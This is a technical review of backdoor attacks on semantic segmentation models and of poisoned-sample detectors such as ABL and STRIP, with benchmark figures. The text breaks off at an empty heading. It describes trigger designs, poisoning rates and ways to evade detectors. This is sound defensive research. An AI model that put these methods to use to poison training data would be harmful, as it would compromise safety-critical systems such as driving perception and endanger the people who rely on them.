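# Detecting backdoor-poisoned samples in semantic segmentation models

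## How segmentation backdoors work and what a detector has to find

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model produce an output the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The model otherwise works normally. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by tampering with the model's training data. Researchers first studied these attacks in image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, but semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel, are also vulnerable. A backdoored driving model might normally label cars correctly but label them as road whenever a certain sticker is in view.

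Poisoned-sample detectors are one defence against backdoors. They try to identify the images that plant a backdoor or the images that trigger it. Most were developed for classifiers and do poorly on segmentation models. Detection is a different task in segmentation because an attacker can leave nearly all of an image and its labels unchanged.

### What a segmentation model computes

A colour photograph H pixels high and W pixels wide is an H × W × 3 array of numbers. A segmentation model turns that array into a label map of the same height and width, with one class per pixel. For the pixel in row i and column j, the model outputs K probabilities, c(i,j,1) to c(i,j,K), one per class, which add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

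Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs from 50 cities used in much of this research, has 19 classes. Some are countable objects, such as cars and people. Others are "stuff" with no clear shape, such as road, sky and vegetation. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases its study of segmentation attacks on this distinction but calls stuff "background", hence the B in attack names such as O2B.

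Training requires a mask for each image: a label map, normally drawn by human annotators, that gives the true class y(i,j) of every pixel. The usual training loss is cross-entropy averaged over the pixels:

L = −(1/HW) Σ log c(i, j, y(i,j)), summed over all i and j.

A pixel whose true class gets probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the cross-entropy sum, and one whose true class gets 0.05 adds about 3.0. Every pixel has the same weight in the average, so in a Cityscapes image scaled to 512 × 1024 (524,288 pixels), a distant pedestrian covering 500 pixels has about a thousandth of the total weight.

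A different metric, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures accuracy. The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true mask assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. mIoU is the average of this ratio over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one such as road.

A pixel's label also depends on much more than its own neighbourhood. DeepLab, a widely used family of models, applies filters with several spacings in parallel and merges the results. *ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this captures both fine detail and the wider scene. This wider context helps with ordinary accuracy, since a grey patch between two kerbs is probably road, but it also means a pattern on a wall can change how the model labels a car on the other side of the picture.

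### From one flipped label to part of a mask

In the classifier version, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and changes each image's single label to the same incorrect target class. This share is called the poisoning rate. BadNets, the 2017 attack that started this literature, used a small visible patch as the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that BadNets had a near-perfect success rate on triggered images and barely changed accuracy on clean ones.

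In segmentation the attacker edits part of a mask instead. Take a picture of 4 × 6 pixels with building (B), car (C), road (R) and sidewalk (S), and an attacker who aims to make cars vanish into the road:

```
true mask          poisoned mask

B B B B B B        B B B B B B
B C C B S S        B R R B S S
R C C R S S        R R R R S S
R R R R R S        R R R R R S
```

Here, car is the victim class, road is the target class, and four of the 24 labels have changed. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), the first work on the subject, represents this edit as a K × K matrix of zeros and ones, where K is the number of classes and each row contains a single one. A one in row "car", column "road" relabels every car pixel as road. The other rows have their ones on the diagonal, which leaves those classes unchanged.

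A model trained on enough such pairs should output the left-hand map for the clean picture and the right-hand map when the trigger is present. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of victim pixels in triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. If the model labels three of the four car pixels as road, the ASR is 0.75. Because the ASR is a ratio of pixel counts, large nearby cars affect it more than small distant ones.

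A model trained only on clean data can still have a nonzero ASR. Li and colleagues found that such models scored 0 when the attack aimed to have people labelled as palm trees. They scored 15 to 17 per cent in a cruder attack that aimed to have every pixel labelled "wall", presumably because much of an indoor scene is wall anyway.

When the attack fully succeeds in the toy picture, building and sidewalk keep an intersection over union of 1, but road drops to 0.64 (7 correct pixels out of a union of 11) and car drops to 0. The mIoU falls to 0.66, even though 20 of 24 pixels are right. This drop appears only when the model is shown the trigger. On clean test images, Zhang and colleagues measured an mIoU of 0.632 for an untouched model and between 0.626 and 0.631 for the same architecture carrying one of four backdoors, so ordinary validation would pass all of them.

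So a detector has to work from less obvious evidence: the trigger's pixels, a region of the mask that contradicts the image, and, once a model has trained on enough poisoned samples, that model's unusual reaction to the trigger. A classifier's poisoned images all carry the target label, so a detector can compare them with correctly labeled images of that class. But poisoned masks all differ from one another, as Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) note in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, because each is the mask of a real street scene with the cars relabeled.

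### Filtering training data and screening inputs

The phrase "poisoned-sample detection" covers two jobs, and papers tend to use it for both.

One job is to filter a training set. The defender has every image and mask, has time, and controls the training run, so can track the model's loss on each image as training proceeds. But the defender doesn't know which images are clean, and may not have a small trusted set of clean ones. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues lists limited access to such a set among the practical constraints on defences. In principle, this is the easier position, because the known segmentation attacks all pair images with wrong labels. The survey describes such "dirty-label" poisons as often the easiest kind for data filters to catch, though that assessment is based mostly on experience with classifiers.

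Filtering is difficult because a backdoor can survive when only a few poisoned images remain. One attack from Zhang and colleagues, which makes a model label cars as people, reached an ASR of 0.935 when 20 per cent of the training images were poisoned and 0.894 at 5 per cent. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 images, 200 of them poisoned, and removes 150 poisoned images and no clean ones. The remaining 850 images include 50 poisoned ones, a rate of 5.9 per cent. If those 50 are as effective as the ones removed, the attack will be almost as successful as before. The strongest variant that Lan and colleagues tested still had an ASR of 67 per cent at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, or about 30 of the 2,975 images in the Cityscapes training set. A filter that misses some poisoned images can still help if a person reviews what it flags, since a few examples may be enough to recognise the trigger and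 search for the rest by hand.

The other job is to screen inputs to a model that is already running. The defender has the trained model, its output probabilities, perhaps its internal features, and one new image, which is a triggered input if it contains the trigger. The image comes with no mask, so the defender can't look for a wrong label and has to rely on the image itself and the model's response to it. The detector also has little time to decide. On a car camera running at ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags one clean frame in a hundred raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. But a trigger such as a sticker on a parked van usually stays in view for many frames, so the detector gets more than one chance to catch it, though the chances are probably not independent.

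A method that suits one job may be useless for the other. Methods that compare predictions with masks work only on training data. Methods that rely on a model's reaction to the trigger need a model that has already learnt the backdoor, so someone filtering data to avoid such a model has to train one first.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector reduces each image to one number, the detection score, and flags the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a higher score means a more suspicious image, and a detector gives five clean images scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and five poisoned images scores of 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80.

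With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the five poisoned images, so its recall, the share of poisoned images flagged, is 0.6. It also flags one of the five clean images, a false positive rate of 0.2. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean images left unflagged, here (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but recall falls to 0.2 and balanced accuracy to 0.6.

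The AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate as the threshold moves, so it doesn't depend on which threshold the defender chooses. It equals the probability that a random poisoned image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. In this example, the poisoned image has the higher score in 18 of the 25 possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean image, so the AUC is 0.72. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC well below 0.5 means the detector usually scores clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

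Recall is informative only alongside the false positive rate. A detector that flags 10% of images at random has a recall of 0.10 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so a published recall of 0.10 is at best a small achievement and may be no better than chance. Some papers use terms from access control instead. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that the detector misses, or one minus recall, and the false rejection rate is the same as the false positive rate. Others add accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. Both accuracy and F1 depend on the mix of clean and poisoned images in the test. Tests usually use about half of each, but a real stream of camera frames would contain hardly any triggered ones, so even a decent detector's flags would mostly be false alarms.

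### What the known attacks change

The original attack from Li and colleagues comes in two versions. One adds a black line eight pixels wide to the image. The other leaves the image unchanged and uses something already in the scene as the trigger. In their example the trigger was a wall, and they relabelled the person as a palm tree in training images that showed both a wall and a person. A detector that looks for foreign pixels can't find the second version, because only the mask is wrong.

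Later papers use different names and different triggers for this attack. Zhang and colleagues call it HBA, for hidden backdoor attack, and use the black line. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi and colleagues call it FGBA and use a natural object, a building in their illustration. They expand FGBA as "Feature-space Gradient-based Backdoor Attack", although Li and colleagues' own name was fine-grained backdoor attack. Detection results for HBA and FGBA therefore apply to different triggers, even though both papers cite the same 2021 work.

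The Object-Free Backdoor Attack (OFBA; Mao et al., 2023) puts a patch on the victim object itself. Its target class is fixed, but according to *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026), the victim class and trigger position vary during training, so the attacker can choose a victim later by choosing where to put the patch.

The Influencer Backdoor Attack (IBA) keeps the trigger off the victim. Lan and colleagues placed a Hello Kitty picture of 55 × 55 pixels, about 0.6 per cent of the image, on a wall or on the road, and the model labelled cars elsewhere in the scene as road. Moving the trigger further from the victim weakened the attack only modestly. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the basic attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 62 per cent with the trigger within 60 pixels of the victim and 55 per cent with it 120 to 150 pixels away. A detector therefore cannot assume that the trigger and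 the mislabelled pixels are in the same place. Lan and colleagues also printed the trigger on a large sheet, filmed it outdoors, and got an ASR of about 60 per cent over 265 video frames.

IBA has two stronger variants. One places the trigger as close to the victim as possible in the training images. The other assigns wrong labels to another 50,000 scattered pixels in each poisoned mask, nearly a tenth of the mask, choosing from classes already present in the image. The distance between trigger and victim then has almost no effect on the attack, but the wrong labels leave visible speckle in the mask, which most of the other attacks do not.

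ConSeg, an attack by Abbasi and colleagues, uses a natural object as its trigger, such as a motorcycle cut from another photograph in the same dataset. The attack also adds the motorcycle's own label to the mask, so the trigger is labeled correctly. It relabels the victim's pixels as the target class, except for a few that get the labels of classes often seen near the target, such as sidewalk beside road. By default, there are about twenty of these exceptions in a 256 × 256 pixel image.

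All of these attacks relabel every object of the victim class. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes a later, narrower kind of attack on models that combine colour and thermal camera images. The attacker puts the trigger on one chosen car, and only that car's labels change.

BadSeg, the framework of Zhang and colleagues, uses mostly faint geometric shapes as triggers and widens the range of relabellings. Object-to-object (O2O) attacks relabel cars as people, and object-to-background (O2B) attacks relabel cars as road, as the older attacks did. Background-to-object (B2O) attacks label empty road as cars, and background-to-background (B2B) attacks relabel sidewalk as road. Two further kinds restrict when the backdoor fires. An instance-level attack affects only the marked object, so in a street with six cars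 the model may miss one and still label the other five correctly. A conditional attack needs both the trigger and another condition, which in their tests was that the car is red. The model still labels a red car without the trigger, or a blue car with it, as a car.

These attacks differ greatly in what a detector has to find. B2B can change a large part of a mask, while an instance-level attack may alter the labels of only one small car in a crowded street. With the conditional attack, the correct answer also depends on what the detector looks for. A picture of a blue car with the trigger still gets a normal label map, so a detector should flag it if it looks for the trigger but not if it looks for misbehaviour.

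### The 2026 benchmark and the strength of its attacks

Most of what anyone knows about detectors on segmentation comes from the defence tests in *Poisoning the Pixels*, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the first benchmark of its kind. They ran most experiments on BDD100K, a driving dataset of 100,000 images with varied weather and lighting, of which 10,000 have segmentation masks. The main model was ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, with a segmentation head on top. They set nine attacks against six defences. Fine-tuning and pruning try to repair a model and detect nothing. The other four are the detectors, or contain one:

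- ABL (Anti-Backdoor Learning) separates training images by their loss.
- STRIP disturbs an input and measures how uncertain the predictions become.
- TeCo corrupts an input in 15 ways, such as blur, noise and fog, and compares the effects.
- Beatrix looks for unusual correlations among a model's internal features.

They judged ABL by the ASR that remained after retraining, and the other three by how well they told clean images from triggered ones. The test sets held 250 of each for STRIP, 500 of each for TeCo and 100 of each for Beatrix. Before any defence, the attacks had these success rates:

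| Attack | Trigger | Relabelling | ASR without defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBA | black line | object to background | 0.18 |
| OFBA | patch on the victim | object to background | 0.79 |
| IBA | logo near the victim | object to background | 0.83 |
| O2O | faint shape on the car | car to person | 0.94 |
| O2B | faint shape on the car | car to road | 0.94 |
| B2O | faint shape on the road | road to car | 0.98 |
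| B2B | several small shapes | sidewalk to road | 0.93 |
| Instance-level | faint shape on one car | that car to road | 0.91 |
| Conditional | faint shape on a red car | red car to road | 0.92 |

The six BadSeg figures match those Zhang and colleagues report for a high poisoning rate of 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, they report success rates between 0.85 and 0.93.

HBA stands out. With the trigger in full view, more than four in five victim pixels still escape the target class. STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix all depend on a triggered input provoking something abnormal in the model, and in this case the model hardly reacts. If one of them misses HBA's triggered inputs, that says little against it, because there is not much backdoor behaviour to detect. (A filter for training data has no such excuse. The wrong labels are in the masks whether or not the model learnt anything from them.)

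It isn't clear why HBA does so badly here. Li and colleagues used the same kind of trigger to turn people into palm trees and reported ASRs of 78 to 83 per cent on three models and ADE20K, a dataset of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. Abbasi and colleagues tested the natural-object version and measured 72 to 87 per cent even on BDD100K, across six combinations of model and backbone. Datasets, models and class pairs differ between these studies, so the trigger may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues re-implemented all three older attacks with common settings, and another of their results suggests that their HBA is not quite the original. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how alike two images are, of 10.74 decibels between clean images and HBA's triggered ones. Blackening a fraction f of an image cannot push that ratio below −10 log₁₀ f, so at least 8.4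 per cent of the image must have changed. An eight-pixel line covers that much only if the image is under 95 pixels high. Either the benchmark's line was far thicker than the original, which would be expected to make the attack stronger, or Zhang and colleagues computed the ratio on rescaled pixel values.

Attack strength also varies with the model, dataset and victim class. Brosch and Maag trained two models on Cityscapes with eight attacks at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. Undefended ASRs ranged from 61 to 97 per cent on DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, and from 26 to 95 per cent on SegFormer, a transformer. The two IBA variants fell from 89 and 97 per cent on DeepLabV3+ to 26 and 29 per cent on SegFormer. Lan and colleagues had found SegFormer to be the more susceptible kind of model, but they used a much smaller version of it. On ADE20K, Brosch and Maag could not produce a backdoor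 strong enough to be worth defending against. When Zhang and colleagues kept road as the target class and changed the victim class, the ASR was 94 per cent for cars, 41 per cent for riders and 1 per cent for trains, which are rare in the data.

A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the ASR of the same model on the same data. In the benchmark, the ASR is between 0.79 and 0.98 for eight of the nine attacks, so a detector that misses the triggered inputs in those eight cases is missing a working backdoor.

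## Isolating samples by their training loss

Of the benchmark's four detectors, only Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) filters training data. It ranks images by their training loss, so it needs no trusted clean images. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) designed it for image classifiers, which usually learn poisoned images sooner than clean ones.

### Why classifiers learn the trigger early

A classifier needs time to learn what cats look like, because cats differ in pose, colour and background. Poisoned images are easier to learn because they all carry the trigger and the same target label. The model can fit them all by learning a single pattern and ignoring the rest of the picture.

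Li, Koren and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. They ran nine attacks, each poisoning 10 per cent of the images. In all nine, the average loss dropped faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs. Stronger attacks produced faster drops. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that a model learns slowly either makes a weak backdoor or needs many more poisoned images.

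Deleting the lowest-loss images after a few epochs doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Poisoned images have low losses on average, but some have high losses and would escape the filter, and some attacks still succeed when only 50 or 100 poisoned images remain. Waiting longer doesn't help, since the losses on easy clean images fall too. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on data poisoned with BadNets, only 26 per cent of the lowest-loss images carried the trigger, compared with the 10 per cent expected from picking at random.

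### Local gradient ascent and unlearning

ABL therefore changes the loss function in early training. Write ℓ for the cross-entropy loss on one image and γ for a threshold, which Li, Koren and colleagues set to 0.5. Their "local gradient ascent" minimises

L_LGA = average over all images of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

When ℓ is above γ, the sign is +1 and training lowers ℓ as usual. When ℓ is below γ, the sign is −1 and training raises ℓ, so clean images tend to stay around a loss of 0.5. At that loss, the model gives the image's label a probability of 0.61.

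Partway through training, a clean picture of a cat might have a loss of 0.45 because its label has probability 0.64, and a poisoned image might have a loss of 0.02 because its target label has probability 0.98. Both losses are below the threshold, so training now tries to raise them. The gradient on the label's raw output score has a size of one minus the label's probability, which is 0.36 for the cat and 0.02 for the poisoned image. The cat's loss therefore soon rises back above the threshold, while the poisoned image's loss barely changes. This is one plausible reason why the two groups separate. Li, Koren and colleagues explain the separation only by speed, saying that poisoned losses fall too fast for the threshold to hold them.

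After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the images with the lowest losses, by default 1 per cent of the training set. In the BadNets test, all the isolated images were poisoned, compared with 26 per cent without local gradient ascent. Local gradient ascent also raised precision from 89 to 100 per cent on a traffic-sign dataset and from 21 to 100 per cent on a subset of ImageNet.

By this point the model has learnt the backdoor. ABL trains it normally on the full dataset for another 60 epochs to restore its accuracy, then spends the last 20 epochs minimising

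L_GGA = (average ℓ over the remaining images) − (average ℓ over the isolated images)

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated images, this time with no threshold, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label. On CIFAR-10 the isolated set holds 500 images, so 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned ones stay in the training data throughout. ABL's success depends on the unlearning. The ASR stayed at 100 per cent when Li, Koren and colleagues discarded the isolated 1 per cent and retrained from scratch, but fell to 3 per cent when they used unlearning.

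Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average ASR from 98 to 8 per cent, and accuracy on clean images rose from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. The average ASR fell to 7 per cent on the traffic signs and 6 per cent on the ImageNet subset. ABL did worse against Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 16 per cent. Li, Koren and colleagues suspected that such triggers are harder to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns.

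### Exceptions among classifiers

Later work found that poisoned images aren't always the first ones a classifier learns. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that classifiers learn them early in most cases, but that in some BadNets runs the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, even though the resulting backdoor was strong. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) likewise found that models learn some attacks faster than clean data and others more slowly. Its method compares each image's loss throughout training with that of known clean images.

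*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that ABL's recall was 0.95 and 0.93 in two of six settings and 0.02 or lower in the other four. In those four, ABL also flagged about 5 per cent of the clean images. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about 5 per cent of the poisoned ones, so ABL did worse than chance.

Li, Koren and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way for an attacker to keep poisoned losses high without controlling the training process. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) later described one, which uses several target classes. The loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly only with a single target class, and with ten it was higher than the loss on clean images. Presumably the trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the model also has to recognise what is in the image.

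Segmentation backdoors have much the same property even with one target class. To label cars as road, a model has to identify which pixels are cars, which requires learning a good part of the ordinary task. This is a reason to doubt that it learns the backdoor first.

### What changes when the loss is an average over pixels

The simplest way to adapt ABL is to let ℓ be the cross-entropy averaged over all the pixels of an image. The two published tests on segmentation describe no other adaptation. The formulas stay the same, but the threshold and the ranking now apply to each image's average pixel loss.

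Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on 95 per cent of an image's pixels, and only 0.1 on the remaining 5 per cent. The average loss is 0.16, far below the threshold of 0.5, so local gradient ascent starts to raise it. Yet the model probably still misclassifies the remaining 5 per cent, which may be the pedestrians. A threshold of 0.5 keeps a classifier from fitting an image more closely once it has roughly learnt it, but the same threshold could stop a segmentation model from ever learning small objects.

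The ranking changes because most labels in a poisoned mask are correct, so most of the loss reflects how hard the scene is to segment. The trigger mainly affects the loss in the victim region, and a small region barely changes the image's average loss. The lowest-loss 1 per cent may therefore be mostly easy clean scenes with few objects and boundaries, such as an empty road under an open sky. Such a scene often has no cars, so an attacker who relabels cars can't poison it. In that case, the isolated set could contain a smaller share of poisoned images than the full training set.

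One argument against this hypothesis is that relabelling cars as road also removes boundaries from the mask, so a model that has learnt the backdoor may fit the poisoned mask more easily than the original. Neither published test reports which images had the lowest losses.

### ABL in the 2026 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran ABL against all nine of their attacks.

| Attack | ASR before ABL | ASR after ABL | mIoU on clean images after ABL |
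|---|---|---|---|
| HBA | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| OFBA | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| IBA | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| O2O | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| O2B | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| B2O | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| B2B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Instance-level | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The ASR fell in every case, but every backdoor that worked before still worked on more than half of the victim pixels. The fall for B2B is very small and may be noise, since Zhang and colleagues give one figure per attack and no measure of variation between runs. The models also became less accurate. Their mIoU was about 0.63 before ABL, and the B2O model lost about a sixth of its mIoU while its ASR fell by 9 per cent.

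ABL lowers the ASR of HBA from 0.18 to 0.16. This fall of about an eighth is smaller in relative terms than the fall for O2O, O2B or OFBA. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the final ASR of 0.16 when they credit ABL with mitigating simpler attacks such as HBA.

It is also unclear how much of ABL they ran. They describe separating images by loss and then retraining on the remaining data, "progressively", but they don't mention gradient ascent on the isolated images. If they isolated only 1 per cent of the images, about 19 per cent of the rest would still have been poisoned even if every isolated image was poisoned, which is more than enough to plant the backdoor again. They don't give the threshold, the isolated fraction or the number of epochs in the main text or the appendices.

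Zhang and colleagues' plots of the training losses are better evidence about isolation, because they don't depend on what happens after it. The curves for clean and poisoned images overlap heavily, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that loss can't reliably identify the poisoned ones. The plots rule out separating the two groups completely by loss. But ABL only needs the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss to be mostly poisoned, and a smoothed curve shows little about such a small fraction.

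*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) found that in classifiers, too, some clean images end training with losses as low as those of poisoned ones. Its defence, HARVEY, therefore repeats the isolation step. Each round trains a model on the lowest-loss half of the data, makes it unlearn the other half, and uses the resulting model to rank all the images again. In the paper's tests, all on classifiers, the final ASR stayed below 2 per cent. HARVEY works only if the first low-loss half contains more than half of the poisoned images. If the losses overlap as heavily in segmentation as the benchmark's plots suggest, it would contain little more than that.

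### ABL in the RePAIR comparison

Brosch and Maag ran ABL against their eight Cityscapes attacks as a baseline for RePAIR, their method for correcting a backdoored model's output. The figures below are percentages before and after ABL.

| Attack | Relabelling | ASR, DeepLabV3+ | ASR, SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, trigger near the victim | car to road | 89 → 84 | 26 → 11 |
| IBA, scattered random labels | car to road | 97 → 95 | 29 → 15 |
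| ConSeg | car to road | 86 → 1 | 89 → 1 |
| OFBA | car to road | 61 → 1 | 45 → 9 |
| O2B | car to road | 95 → 17 | 87 → 62 |
| O2O | car to person | 97 → 90 | 86 → 2 |
| B2O | road to car | 97 → 86 | 94 → 73 |
| B2B | sidewalk to road | 97 → 92 | 95 → 18 |

Averaged over the eight attacks, mIoU on clean images fell from 73 to 41 per cent on DeepLabV3+ and from 76 to 23 per cent on SegFormer, leaving both models too inaccurate to use for driving.

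Some of the ASR figures look like major successes. ABL nearly eliminates the ConSeg attack on both models, although ConSeg had withstood all four defences that Abbasi and colleagues tried, which did not include ABL. Other results depend on the architecture in ways that are hard to explain. ABL nearly eliminates O2O on SegFormer and barely affects it on DeepLabV3+, but it works much better against O2B on DeepLabV3+ than on SegFormer.

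The random-label version of IBA could escape ABL because its labels are noisy. If a tenth of a mask's labels come at random from ten classes, even an ideal model can't get the average loss below about 0.5 without memorising the noise. The poisoned images would then rank near the top by loss, so ABL, which isolates the images with the lowest loss, would miss them. But the version with the trigger near the victim has no such noise, and its ASR still fell by only five points on DeepLabV3+.

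Part of the drop in mIoU probably comes from how Brosch and Maag configured ABL. They kept the original threshold of 0.5, the 20 epochs before isolation and the isolated fraction of 1 per cent. But they left out the 60 epochs of ordinary training that restore accuracy, and they unlearned for 5 epochs at five times the original learning rate. Their figures may therefore understate the accuracy ABL could preserve on these models.

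The unlearning step is also a poor fit for segmentation. In classification, an isolated poisoned image has one label, which is wrong in most attacks. But if cars cover 7 per cent of an isolated street scene, the other 93 per cent of the mask may be correct, and ABL raises the loss on those pixels too. Even with perfect isolation, it would train the model to mislabel buildings and sky.

### Successful isolation or a damaged model

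A lower ASR doesn't prove that ABL found the poisoned images, because the ASR falls whenever victim pixels stop getting the target label, even if their new label is wrong. A model that labelled every pixel "vegetation" would have an ASR of zero against every attack in the table. An mIoU of 23 per cent over 19 classes is roughly what a model would score if it got four classes perfectly right and missed the rest. If the damaged SegFormer had simply stopped predicting "person", the ASR for O2O would have collapsed without the model unlearning anything about the trigger.

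General damage can't explain all the results, though. After ABL, the eight DeepLabV3+ models had fairly similar mIoUs, between 37 and 46 per cent, but their ASRs ranged from 1 to 95 per cent. Five of them were still above 80 per cent, so a backdoor can survive in a badly damaged model. For ConSeg, either ABL isolated the poisoned images well or the damage happened to affect the classes involved.

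The second possibility would fit with easy clean scenes filling the isolated set. Raising the loss on images that are mostly road would make the model less likely to predict "road" anywhere, including on triggered cars. The three attacks with large falls on DeepLabV3+ (ConSeg, OFBA and O2B) all have road as their target class, but so do both versions of IBA and B2B, which barely changed.

The published accuracy figures are not enough to answer this question. Brosch and Maag also report mIoU on triggered inputs, but they exclude the victim pixels, so the score doesn't show whether the cars got their correct label back. The share of victim pixels labelled correctly after ABL would show that, and separate scores for car and road on clean images would show whether the model had lost either class.

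The most direct check would be the precision of the isolated set, which Li, Koren and colleagues reported for classifiers. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Brosch and Maag report it, even in their appendices, although both groups knew which images they had poisoned. In the Cityscapes runs, the isolated set held about 30 images. If only three were poisoned, the same 10 per cent as in the whole training set, ABL isolated them no better than chance. If nearly all were poisoned, isolation by loss works on segmentation and the unlearning step needs fixing.

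## Measuring prediction entropy under superimposed images

Unlike ABL, STRIP ("strong intentional perturbation") screens inputs to a model that is already running, using only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images. Gao, Xu and colleagues (*STRIP*, 2019) designed it for classifiers with a trigger that works on any picture. When a defender superimposes a photograph of a truck on one of a cat, a classifier usually becomes less certain of its prediction. If the cat photograph carries the trigger, the classifier tends to keep predicting the target class, whatever else is in the picture.

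### The score and the threshold

STRIP blends the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. For blend n, the model gives probabilities y₁ to y_M for its M classes. STRIP computes their Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, and averages it over the blends:

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, summed over the M classes

H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ, summed over the N blends

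The entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and log₂ M bits when all M classes are equally likely, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes. STRIP flags the input if H is at or below a threshold.

Suppose a model has four classes and N is 4. For a clean image, the blends might give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Their entropies are 1, 1.5, 2 and 0 bits, so the mean, H, is about 1.13 bits. With the trigger added, all four blends might give the target class a probability of 0.99 and one other class the remaining 0.01. Each blend then has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so H is also about 0.08 bits.

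The defender has no triggered inputs to calibrate with, so the threshold has to come from clean images. Gao and colleagues compute H for a set of clean images, fit a normal distribution, choose an acceptable false positive rate and use the matching percentile as the threshold. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. For a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.27, which would flag the triggered picture in the example and pass the clean one.

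The formula measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction for each blend, not whether the blends get different labels. If the model assigned four blends to four different classes with complete confidence, H would be 0 and STRIP would flag the image, even though all four predictions differed. Gao and colleagues explain the method by the variation in predicted classes, so it relies on variation and uncertainty occurring together. They may occur together less reliably on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the clean scores averaged only about 0.2 bits.

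### Results on classifiers and ways around them

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs per setting, making 100 blends of each. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, STRIP detected every triggered input on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs, but on MNIST, with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85 per cent. The paper's summary nevertheless puts the overall miss rate below 1 per cent. On a smaller CIFAR-10 model, STRIP also missed a few triggered images, but most of these no longer activated the backdoor.

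STRIP also worked on faint and large triggers. It missed 0.1 per cent of triggered inputs when the trigger was 90 per cent transparent, and none when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image. Speed wasn't a serious problem on the traffic signs, where ten blends were enough and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to an ordinary prediction time of 4.6 milliseconds. A segmentation model, however, would need a full pass over a much larger image for every blend.

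Attackers can evade STRIP in several ways, even on classifiers. Gao and colleagues tested one themselves by blending poisoned images with clean ones and adding the blends to the training data with random labels. The attack still succeeded 99.95 per cent of the time, and clean and triggered inputs came to have similar entropies. However, the entropy of clean inputs rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum, which a defender could notice.

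In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) added training images that carry distorted copies of the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model learns to respond only to something very close to the real trigger, so a defence that disturbs the trigger is likely to switch the backdoor off and fail to detect it. They report that the technique lets four older attacks evade seven defences, and they name image overlaying as one of the methods it targets. In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) had already used similar training in an attack on medical images, which among other things makes a segmentation model label kidney tumours as healthy kidney.

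STRIP's most important weakness for segmentation is that it can be unreliable when a trigger works only on some classes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. They trained a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger worked on seven of the ten classes. The model classified 98 per cent of triggered images from those classes as "horse", but only 12 per cent of triggered trucks and 20 per cent of triggered ships. The entropies of clean and triggered inputs still differed visibly, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender who had only clean images for setting the threshold could not rely on STRIP. Segmentation backdoors are typically class-specific too, since the trigger relabels only the pixels of the victim class.

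### What blending does to a street scene

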